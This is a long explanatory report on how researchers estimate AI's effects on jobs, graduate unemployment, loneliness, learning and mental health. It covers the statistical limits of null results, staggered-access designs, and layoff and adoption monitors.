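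Adjusting a local estimate to apply to the whole economy can change it substantially. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots, allowing for cheaper goods and higher profits elsewhere roughly halved the estimated effect on employment.

An effect can also be clear inside workplaces but undetectable nationally. In a 2022 study of online job advertisements, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues found that establishments whose work suited AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs as they adopted it between 2010 and 2018. They detected no effect on total employment or wages in the more exposed occupations and industries. Hiring elsewhere may have offset the reduction, or too few establishments may have used AI to affect the national figures.

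### Filling the gap with a model

Comparing groups can't measure the effects of AI that all the groups share, so economists estimate those effects with models of how firms, workers and consumers respond to one another. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025) models workers who build up skills and change occupation as AI alters the value of those skills, while wages adjust. A model like this counts only once a person who moves from accounting to care work. But its national total depends on assumptions about skills, wages and demand that a comparison of groups can't test.

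In the model in Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), AI reduces the human work needed for existing products, but those products also become cheaper and sell more, which requires more work, and AI makes new products worth developing. If producers can expand at once, total hours of paid work don't fall at all, which shows how much one assumption can matter. Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

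If expansion takes time, hours fall first and recover later. A sudden gain in AI's efficiency cuts hours by 4.6% immediately. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. The largest loss is therefore about 18 times greater if the gain is assumed to be sudden. Esposito and Zhang consider the gradual path closer to how firms have adopted AI. The long-run result depends on another assumption, about how much less people choose to work as they become richer.

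Esposito and Zhang looked for signs of either process in data on jobs gained and lost at American establishments up to early 2026. They found no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and its job losses at existing businesses or job creation at new ones. Their model predicts this if AI spreads slowly. But we would also see no relationship if AI had no effect on employment, so we can't tell from these data whether the model is right.

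Because of new firms, a national total can be very different from a total for existing firms. Esposito and Zhang report that American firms operating before 1978 had 5.69 million fewer jobs in 1998 than in 1978, while firms that started later had added 43.13 million. A study that followed only the older firms would have found a large loss in a period when total employment grew by over 37 million. New firms are always replacing old ones, so these figures don't show that computers created the new jobs. But they are a reason for caution about the payroll study's main sample, which excludes every firm founded since January 2021. Esposito and Zhang cite research that found 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help founders with their work. The increase is in applications and registrations, and it is too early to know how many jobs the businesses will create.

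### What a null result excludes

A result is not statistically significant when its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, includes zero. But the same interval may also include a large loss of jobs. Meng and Chen asked how large a loss the null results on AI and employment exclude. Their benchmark was the loss under full conversion, their term for employers turning every hour saved by AI into less employment.

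The main example is a new estimate of the Yale Budget Lab's comparison between occupations, based on the government's monthly household survey. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations rose by 1.3% relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 5.0% fall to a 7.6% rise.

To find the full-conversion loss, Meng and Chen need to know how much more the exposed group uses AI. They assume that hours of AI use rise in proportion to Anthropic's observed exposure score, so that an occupation with a score of 100% would use AI for 46% of its working time. Their figures imply that the exposed group's average score is about 28 points higher. The rest is arithmetic:

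0.46 × 28% = 13% more working time spent using AI

13% × 0.36 hours saved per hour of use = a loss of 4.6%

The interval excludes only losses larger than 5.0%, so it doesn't exclude full conversion. In Meng and Chen's comparison, the data allow a loss of up to 0.39 hours of work for each hour of AI use, and workers report saving 0.36 hours.

They did the same for a similar comparison by Chandar, one of the payroll study's economists, and for separate official employment estimates covering 686 occupations. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

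| Comparison | Estimated relative change in employment | 95% confidence interval | Loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, re-estimated, early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% | 4.6% |
| Chandar, re-estimated, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% | 3.8% |
| 686 occupations, 2022 to 2025, per standard deviation of exposure | −0.7% | −2.2% to +0.8% | 1.2% to 1.4% |

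All three intervals include the full-conversion loss. For the 686 occupations, the standard error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% before the interval could exclude it. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, that would take roughly four to eight times as much data.

If all the time that workers report saving were converted into shorter hours or fewer jobs, total working hours would fall by 1.4% to 2.2%. With about 163 million Americans in work, that equals 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs, about as many as the three million that Levanon counts as missing from white-collar work. The null results are therefore compatible with a loss of that size, no loss, or a gain.

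### The assumptions behind the bounds

Meng and Chen describe their bounds as conditional, because they depend on several assumptions:

- AI use rises in proportion to the exposure score.
- Each hour of AI use has the same percentage effect on employment in every occupation.
- The mix of occupations within each group stays the same.
- The survey of AI use and the employment survey describe the same kinds of workers.
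- Nothing else changed employment more in exposed occupations than in others.
- AI doesn't affect the comparison group.

The first assumption is probably the most doubtful. Meng and Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations and found that AI hours rose with exposure only about 23% as steeply as the assumption requires, with a confidence interval from −9% to 56%. They caution that this pattern may not hold for individual occupations. If it did, the exposed group would spend only about 3% more of its time using AI. Full conversion would then mean a relative loss of about 1%, and the null result would be even weaker evidence about whether it had happened. The null result could rule out full conversion only if AI hours rose at least 10% more steeply than the assumption requires.

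The last assumption fails if displaced workers moved into the comparison group. The largest loss compatible with the data would then be smaller than the bound.

Meng and Chen also chose their method, including the rule for selecting occupations, after seeing the relevant results. One version of the Yale comparison, which removes the 2015 to 2019 trend, appeared to exclude full conversion with 499 random resamples of the data. With almost two million resamples, the bound was 0.38, just above the benchmark of 0.36, so the comparison no longer excluded it.

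The null results are still useful, and they will become more informative as people use AI more. If the exposed group's extra AI time doubled and each hour of use still saved as much, full conversion would mean a loss of over 9%. An interval as wide as the current Yale one, centred on the same estimate, would then easily exclude a loss that large.

### Why unemployment rates hide job losses

Unemployment is a weak measure of lost jobs because people don't stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed and that 45% of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, either by finding a job or by giving up the search.

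Suppose an occupation loses 100 jobs a month for 39 months. Each month 25 more people become unemployed and 45% of the unemployed leave unemployment, so the number unemployed settles at about 56 (25 ÷ 0.45). By the end, the occupation has lost 3,900 jobs, but about 56 of the people who held them are unemployed. Over the period, the average number unemployed is under 3% of the average number displaced so far.

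The true share could be higher, since beginners who can't find a first job may search for longer. But the calculation helps explain how employment in an occupation can fall a good deal while its unemployment rate hardly moves. It also means a null result for unemployment is weaker evidence than a null result for employment.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu looked for an effect among the people they thought most likely to show it, those aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They chose the summer of 2026 because firms may cut hiring before they lay anyone off, and new graduates look for work from June to August. They expected the class of 2026 to be the first to enter the labour market after AI had become common at work.

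Unemployment in the group Fairlie and Wu studied is nearly two percentage points higher in the three summer months than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 only with earlier summers. SIEPR puts graduate unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, while TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) gives Fairlie and Wu's summer figure as 7.3%. Comparing the two would suggest a sudden rise of 1.7 points, most of which is probably seasonal.

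The unemployment rate for young graduates was 6.3% in the summer of 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, so 7.3% is within the recent range. It hadn't risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two points without changing that result. However, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely.

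How much this null result means depends on the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A simple calculation for a survey of about this size assumes that 1,000 recent graduates in the labour force respond each month, giving 3,000 responses each summer, and that their usual unemployment rate is 7%.

standard error for one summer = √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 3,000) = 0.47 points

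Comparing one summer with the average of the four before it adds the error in that average:

standard error of the difference = 0.47 × √(1 + ¼) = 0.52 points

A study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect only if the true effect is at least 2.8 standard errors. For this survey, that is 1.5 percentage points, or a rise in unemployment among recent graduates from 7% to 8.5%. If AI raised the rate by one point, the survey would show a significant increase only 48% of the time.

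Even this is optimistic, because the survey interviews the same households for four months in a row. The 3,000 responses over a summer come from about 1,500 people, many of whom give the same answer each month. If the responses carry no more information than 1,500 independent ones, the smallest reliably detectable rise is 2.1 points, and the chance of detecting a one-point rise is 27%.

Under the optimistic assumptions, the one-point rise in graduate unemployment between the summers of 2022 and 2026 has a confidence interval from −0.3 to +2.3 points, so the rate may have risen by more than a third or not at all.

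The choice of baseline could also hide part of an effect. Suppose AI raised graduate unemployment by half a point in 2024, one point in 2025 and one and a half points in 2026. The average of the four earlier summers would include about 0.4 points of AI's effect, so the comparison would show a rise of only 1.1 points. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years because nobody agrees when AI use became widespread and because the pandemic had disrupted the earlier data.

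Combining more months gives a larger sample. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), for example, averages the same survey over the twelve months to March. Four times as many responses would at best halve the standard error. But an annual average mixes the summer, when new graduates are looking for their first jobs, with months when many of them have found one.

### What the graduate result does rule out

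The survey helps in interpreting the payroll gap because it could easily have detected a very large effect. If 12 of every 100 jobs for young workers were missing and everyone left without one was looking for work, young workers' unemployment rate would have risen by about ten points. Fairlie and Wu's data cover only graduates, but many graduates work in exposed jobs, and the data show no rise close to that size.

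Several explanations are possible. The young people may have taken less exposed jobs, continued studying or stopped looking for work. Even without AI, employment might not have grown by 10%, or the payroll company's clients may have cut young staff more than other employers did. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore evidence against the top row of the table of movers and lost jobs, at least for the country as a whole, and makes the lower rows more likely.

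The importance of a null result also depends on which prediction it tests. Fairlie and Wu cite a 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Their figures are good evidence that nothing on that scale had happened by August 2026, but the survey would probably have missed a one-point rise in graduate unemployment.

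## Attributing changes in mental health, learning and other social outcomes

Researchers can score a job's exposure to AI from its occupation, without knowing who uses AI. They have no equivalent measure for studying loneliness, test scores or trust. Two 15-year-olds in the same class may differ only in how much they use AI, and they choose that themselves. If heavy users are lonelier, AI may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

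Without exposure scores, researchers can't make the comparisons behind most of the evidence on jobs, including shift-share instruments built from local occupations. Randomised trials, staggered rollouts and bans can still be used, because they depend on who has access to a technology and when. But they need a group without access, and ChatGPT reached most countries at once. For some outcomes, even non-users are a poor comparison group. For example, trust in the news could fall among people who have never used AI if fake pictures fill their social media feeds.

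### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook spread in a way that suited research much better. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one group of colleges after another, and users needed a college email address until it opened to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey and estimated this regression:

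poor mental health = college effect + survey-wave effect + β × (Facebook available) + controls + error

The first two terms work like the occupation and month effects in the Swedish study of job advertisements. The estimate of β was 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033), equivalent to a rise in depression of about two percentage points from a base of 25%, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

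Access to Facebook greatly changed students' behaviour, since about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005. The estimate also covers whole colleges, including students who never joined but whose friends did, so it is closer to a population effect than an estimate from a trial on scattered individuals would be. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of a pre-trend. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had gained access at different times, a comparison that doesn't assume parallel trends across colleges. Mental health was, if anything, worse among students with longer exposure.

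The main objection is that Facebook started with elite universities and reached community colleges last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last group, a gap about as large as the estimated effect. The estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040) without the first group, and it loses statistical significance if either group is left out. The result therefore depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health at places like Harvard and at community colleges would have changed in parallel. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had the longest exposure and more students at risk, so leaving it out should shrink the estimate. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook and Twitter, answered that a group at higher risk is also more likely to have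 followed its own trend.

To connect the result to the national trend, Braghieri and colleagues compared the effect on severe depression, 2.96 percentage points, with the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019:

2.96 ÷ 12.15 = 24%

They warn that this calculation relies on strong assumptions. It holds only if students' use of Facebook and its effect on them stayed the same after 2005, and if the harm doesn't build up over time, though their own results on length of exposure suggest that it may. Facebook also had no feed of posts in 2005. The study is good evidence that early Facebook harmed students at these colleges, but the 24% is only a rough guide to how much of the later rise Facebook caused.

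### The dispute over smartphones and teenagers

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that social media is unsafe for the teenagers who use it, and that its spread in the early 2010s caused much of the later rise in teenage depression and anxiety. People often confuse these two claims, but Haidt and Rausch separate them and accept that the second is harder to prove.

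The best evidence on the safety of social media comes from trials in which people cut back on it. A meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants found that cutting back reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. An earlier meta-analysis by Ferguson found an average benefit of only 0.088, with a confidence interval that included zero. But a reanalysis that divided the trials in Ferguson's meta-analysis by length found that breaks shorter than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, perhaps because they go through something like withdrawal at first. Longer breaks made people feel better, by 0.156.

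Haidt and Rausch use the trials to estimate an effect on the population. They take a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores are normally distributed, 7.7% of people score below 41. If every score rises by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in the trials, that share drops to 5.0%, a reduction of about a third in probable depression.

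The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that all young people would gain as much as the trials' volunteers, and that those closest to depression would gain as much as everyone else. Participants also knew whether they had given up social media, which may have influenced their answers. But Haidt and Rausch argue that such trials underestimate the harm, because someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online.

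In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) argues that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects of social media on young people's mental health and found small effects or none. She thinks the more likely explanation for links over time is that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites don't show this.

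International comparisons are the main difficulty for the claim about the trend. According to the executive summary of the *World Happiness Report* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago, but elsewhere their happiness hasn't fallen relative to adults', although social media is equally common there. But Haidt and Rausch cite school surveys in which 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, so the pattern depends partly on the measure and the period.

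Tveit and Biele (2025) tried to measure effects on whole communities in *The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health*. They followed 528 Norwegian school cohorts between 2014 and 2024, comparing each cohort's average social media use with its symptoms one to three years later and adjusting for its earlier symptoms. An extra hour a day of average use raised boys' anxiety by 0.09 points on a four-point scale and their depression by 0.04. It had no clear effect on girls, whose mental health problems have risen most. Adjusting for earlier symptoms would also remove from these estimates any harm done before the first survey, and many of these teenagers had been using social media for years by then.

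Tveit and Biele also give the effect on boys' anxiety as 0.70 standard deviations. This looks eight times as large as the Facebook effect, but the two figures aren't comparable. If 0.09 points is 0.70 standard deviations, one standard deviation is only 0.13 points, which is far too small to be the usual difference between individual teenagers and instead describes differences between cohort averages.

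Both sides have plenty of studies to cite. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and teenagers and found that the reports shared less than 1% of their sources.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

In one of the largest early trials of chatbots, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

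By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is evidence that chatbots had an effect, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and therefore chat more.

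The random assignment does allow a comparison between types of chatbot. Voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use, which the assignment had changed. People used the chatbot for 4.4 minutes a day with text and 5.6 or 6.2 minutes with a voice. If a pleasant voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them lonelier, a comparison at equal use leaves out that harm.

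Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did include a group that largely went without AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants. Half lost access for two weeks and the others for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19). The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. General wellbeing and working time didn't change significantly.

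This is fairly good evidence that regular users become a little less lonely when they give up AI for two weeks. But participants rated their own loneliness and knew how long they had gone without AI, which could have affected their answers. Having the control group give up AI for a day only partly addresses this. Two weeks after the trial the difference had grown to 0.16, but by then only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the control group were still responding. If the people who dropped out of one group were lonelier than those who dropped out of the other, that could explain part of the difference.

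The trial is much weaker evidence about national trends. Suppose that 30% of adults use AI as much as these participants did, and that it makes each of them 0.10 standard deviations lonelier. Average loneliness would rise by 0.03 standard deviations, and a survey would need about 17,000 people in each of two years to detect that reliably. The effect on society could also be larger than this, because participants gave up AI while their friends kept using it. If many people ask a chatbot instead of a friend, even people who don't use AI will hear from their friends less.

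Chatbots designed for companionship may have different effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a conversation can make an evening less lonely even if the habit gradually replaces time with other people. Surveys can't show which effect is larger. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that heavy, emotionally dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially for people with little support from others, but those people are also the most likely to seek out a companion.

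### Learning

Supervised exams measure learning more objectively than surveys measure loneliness. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics without AI, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised marks in practice sessions by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

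A World Bank trial in Nigeria (De Simone et al., 2025) found that a six-week after-school programme in which students used a chatbot with teachers' guidance raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the estimate combines the effect of the chatbot with that of the additional teaching.

Both trials support claims about students who used AI in a particular way, but the effect on national results depends on how most students use it, which the trials don't show. Average scores in the international PISA tests also fell sharply between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so a later decline may continue an older one. Children who started school during the pandemic will be taking exams for years, and they will differ from earlier students for reasons unrelated to AI.

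AI can also change the measure. In the Turkish trial, practice marks rose among students who had learned less. If a school's coursework marks rise after 2022, its students may have learned more or chatbots may have done more of the work, and only supervised work can show which.

### Bans and staggered access

Bans and outages can create a comparison group without access to AI, but only if they last long enough and people comply. The four-week Italian ban on ChatGPT was too short to show much about loneliness or learning. If people react to losing AI as they do to giving up social media, the effect in the first days might even be the opposite of the long-term effect.

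Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began in December 2025. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents, which found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms three months later. Because so many kept using them, a change in their mental health, or the lack of one, would be weak evidence about the effects of social media. Teenagers might also have replaced social media with chatbots, which would have made their effects hard to separate, but *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their chatbot use.

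Universities have bought AI licences on different dates, much as they gained access to Facebook on different dates, but a licence changes AI use less because students could already use chatbots for free. Suppose a licence raises the share of students who use AI from 70% to 80%, and AI worsens each user's mental health by 0.10 standard deviations. Average mental health at that university would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. The standard error in the Facebook study was 0.033, even with about 360,000 survey responses, so a similar study of AI licences would have almost no chance of detecting the effect. Schools that block AI on every device, or countries where a chatbot launches late, would offer a bigger difference in use.

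### How many cases to expect among a billion users

A product with a billion weekly users will have many users who become seriously ill or die in any given year, even if the product has no effect on them. The expected number is the usual yearly rate multiplied by the number of users.

| Outcome | Usual rate | Cases a year among a billion users if the product has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mental illness | 1 in 20 adults | 50 million |
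| New psychotic disorder | 27 per 100,000 | 270,000 |
| Suicide | 9 per 100,000 | 90,000 |

The first rate is American and is the one Braghieri and colleagues cite. The second comes from Jongsma and colleagues' (2019) review of international studies, and the third from the World Health Organization's global estimates.

On these figures, about 1,700 weekly users would die by suicide each week, and most of them would have used the chatbot within days of their deaths. Some would have talked to it about their distress. Journalists could therefore find hundreds of such cases whether the chatbot raised the risk, lowered it or made no difference.

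By the same calculation, even a 1% change in suicide risk caused by the chatbot would mean 900 more or 900 fewer deaths each year. Comparing the total with the expected number couldn't reveal a change that small, because nobody knows the expected number precisely enough. Users may be younger or richer than the general population, and if their usual suicide rate were 8 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected number would fall by 10,000. Checking whether people used the chatbot more than usual before a crisis doesn't solve the problem either, since people in crisis may turn to it for help.

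### What individual cases and lawsuits can establish

A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote to a person in distress, whether it suggested getting help, and whether its maker's safeguards worked. One well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure happens and give the company a reason to fix it. But it can't show how often the failure happens, how many people the chatbot helped, or what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

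Courts still have to decide about individuals, and in civil cases they ask whether the claim is more likely true than not. Statistics can help when they show how much more common the harm is among users. If a group's risk is RR times the normal risk, and the whole difference is causal, the probability that the product caused a particular case is roughly:

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Haidt and Rausch cite a British study in which 14-year-old girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. If social media caused all of the extra risk, the probability that it caused a depressed heavy user's depression would be 1.65 ÷ 2.65, or 62%, which is above the 50% threshold in civil court. If half of the extra risk came from other differences between the girls, the probability would be 0.825 ÷ 2.65, or 31%. The formula also leaves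 out cases that the product made worse or brought on earlier.

Lawsuits can also reveal evidence that companies have kept private. In November 2025, documents from a case brought by American school districts revealed a 2020 Meta trial in which randomly chosen users gave up Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, these users reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage. AI companies have detailed records of how people use their chatbots and can vary features at random, so lawsuits against them might reveal similar evidence.

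A verdict on who is responsible for a harm provides little evidence about what caused a broad trend. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) notes that a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health, but the jury didn't have to decide how much of the national rise in depression the companies had caused. Haidt and Rausch ask their readers to apply the same civil standard, because wrongly declaring social media safe would do far more harm than wrongly declaring it harmful. That standard is reasonable for deciding on an age limit, but it doesn't help estimate what share of a trend a technology caused, because overestimating the share is as wrong as underestimating it.

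## Running a monitor of AI's effects

Most studies of AI's effects appear months or years after the events they cover, but governments and journalists want figures sooner. Several organisations now publish figures monthly or more often. Frequent publication introduces its own errors, because definitions change between issues and analysts look at dozens of groups each time.

### What the existing monitors measure

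Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) has three parts. The Canaries Dashboard, a joint project with the payroll company ADP, provides monthly updates to the payroll study of young workers. It covers 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million people with a known occupation in November 2022. The Takeoff Tracker follows 12 national figures for signs of explosive growth driven by AI, and the Adoption Monitor gathers surveys of AI use.

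The Takeoff Tracker could easily attribute an older trend to AI. In May 2026 the lab rated two of the 12 figures as strong evidence of takeoff, three as mild evidence and seven as none. One of the two rated strong is the share of income that goes to capital rather than workers, which qualifies because it keeps rising. The lab describes that rise as long-running, so by the same rule it would probably have rated the figure as strong evidence of takeoff before ChatGPT existed.

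The dashboard includes only firms with records throughout a five-year window. If the lab keeps moving the window forward, from November 2027 the data will no longer include November 2022, the baseline for the changes since ChatGPT's release.

AI companies publish figures on what people use their products for, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index. Ramp, an expense-management company, publishes the share of its business customers that pay for AI. That share rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Such figures are detailed and published quickly, but each set covers only one company's customers, and they do not measure employment.

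The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in two surveys. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to panels of about 200,000 firms, of which 10% to 15% respond, and the results come out every two weeks. Its Annual Business Survey is larger and more detailed, but it has asked about AI only in some years, and its results take about two years to come out.

More than 95% of firms in the two-weekly survey report that AI did not change their number of employees. About half of the rest report an increase and half a decrease. These are shares of firms, not jobs, and large firms use AI more, so the firms reporting a change could employ far more than 5% of workers.

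Sources differ even on how many firms use AI, with estimates for 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. The highest comes from a survey of executives that counts any AI-related technology, including robots and self-driving vehicles. Only 54% of American firms in that survey use language models to generate text. Goldschlag adds that some workers use AI inside other software without knowing it, and that a yes-or-no question treats occasional use the same as constant use.

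A change in a survey's wording can also look like a change in AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then asked about AI use in any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17%. Plotting the published figures as one series would show a sudden 70% rise in adoption.

The remaining sources in this table count layoffs.

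| Monitor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | Employment by age and AI exposure at ADP's client firms | New firms and firms with other payroll companies |
| AI companies' usage indices | Tasks that customers bring to one company's AI | What happens to jobs |
| Ramp's index | Share of its business customers that pay for AI | Free tools and other companies' customers |
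| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Share of firms that report using AI | How many jobs changed |
| Annual Business Survey | Firms' AI use and its effects, in detail | Roughly the last two years |
| Challenger's tally | Announced job cuts and employers' reasons | Posts that employers never fill |
| State layoff notices | Large layoffs, with AI as a possible reason | Small layoffs and hiring freezes |

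### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). They cited AI for 142,393 of these, or 21%, compared with 54,694 a year earlier (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

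AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled, from 4.7%, but the number of cuts attributed to AI grew only 2.6-fold, to 142,393. The share rose faster because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Government cuts alone fell by 92%, to 23,794. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%.

The monthly figures swing widely. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's share of all cuts rose from about 3% to 28% in a month. The tally counts plans when employers announce them, so a few large companies can cause such a jump. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

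Employers also have reasons to blame AI. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Rogelberg that a chief executive would rather tell investors that the world is changing than admit to mismanaging the company. In the same article, the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected firms of presenting layoffs caused by over-hiring as good news. In a 2026 review of research on AI and jobs, Brookings warned that people who are regularly asked how they will use AI to save money have an incentive to credit it with decisions made for other reasons.

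An employer that impresses investors by mentioning AI may expect only trouble from mentioning it to a regulator. New York changed its layoff notices in 2025 to ask whether AI was a reason, and Giella reports that no employer said yes in the following year. Either AI was not a reason for those layoffs or employers did not report it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that New York's form needs clear guidance on what counts.

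More such counts are coming. California's new law requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, but it doesn't change how large a layoff must be to require notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. When the law takes effect in July 2027, recorded AI layoffs there will probably jump, whether or not AI is causing more of them. Connecticut's rules took effect in October 2026. New York's legislature has gone further, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August the bill's sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

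Even honest answers will become less informative because, as Goldschlag points out, the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effect from that of other investments the firm made at the same time. An accurate layoff count would also miss most of the gap the payroll study found, which came from young people not being hired.

### Testing thirty groups a month

The payroll study divides workers into six age groups and five exposure groups, which makes 30 combinations. Suppose a monitor tests each one at the usual 5% significance level, and nothing is happening in any of them. It should still expect 1.5 false alarms a month. If the groups vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

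1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The dashboard covers more than 730 occupations. Testing each of them would produce about 36 false alarms a month.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The payroll study's main table compares four exposure groups with the least exposed group in each of six age groups, which makes 24 comparisons. Four of the 24 pass the ordinary 5% test, and one of those is a gain for workers aged 41 to 49. The corrected threshold is 0.05 ÷ 24, or about 0.2%, so an estimate must be at least about 3.1 times its standard error to pass. Only the estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups pass, at 5.0 and 3.5 times their standard errors. Searching through many groups therefore doesn't explain the young workers' gap, though the test doesn't identify its cause.

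This correction makes small real effects easy to miss. A monitor whose alarms only prompt further research could use a looser rule, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

Repeating a test every month adds little evidence, because neighbouring months share most of their data. Fortune reported in June that the payroll gap had been growing by about half a percentage point a month, but a gap that arose by chance would also last for many months.

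### One payroll study, four headline figures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have changed their headline measure since they first published the payroll study.

| Version of the study | Data up to | Headline figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed jobs within the same firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same |
| August 2026 | July 2025 | 15% | The two most exposed fifths of occupations and the other three, across all firms |
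| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | The same |

The main figure rose from 13% to 16% to 19% across versions, but this isn't enough to show that the effect was growing steadily, because the last figure was calculated differently. The first two come from a regression that removes anything that changes all of a firm's jobs for young workers in the same proportion, while the 19% has no such adjustment. If a software company with mostly exposed jobs stops hiring young people altogether, the freeze adds to the 19% but not to the 13%.

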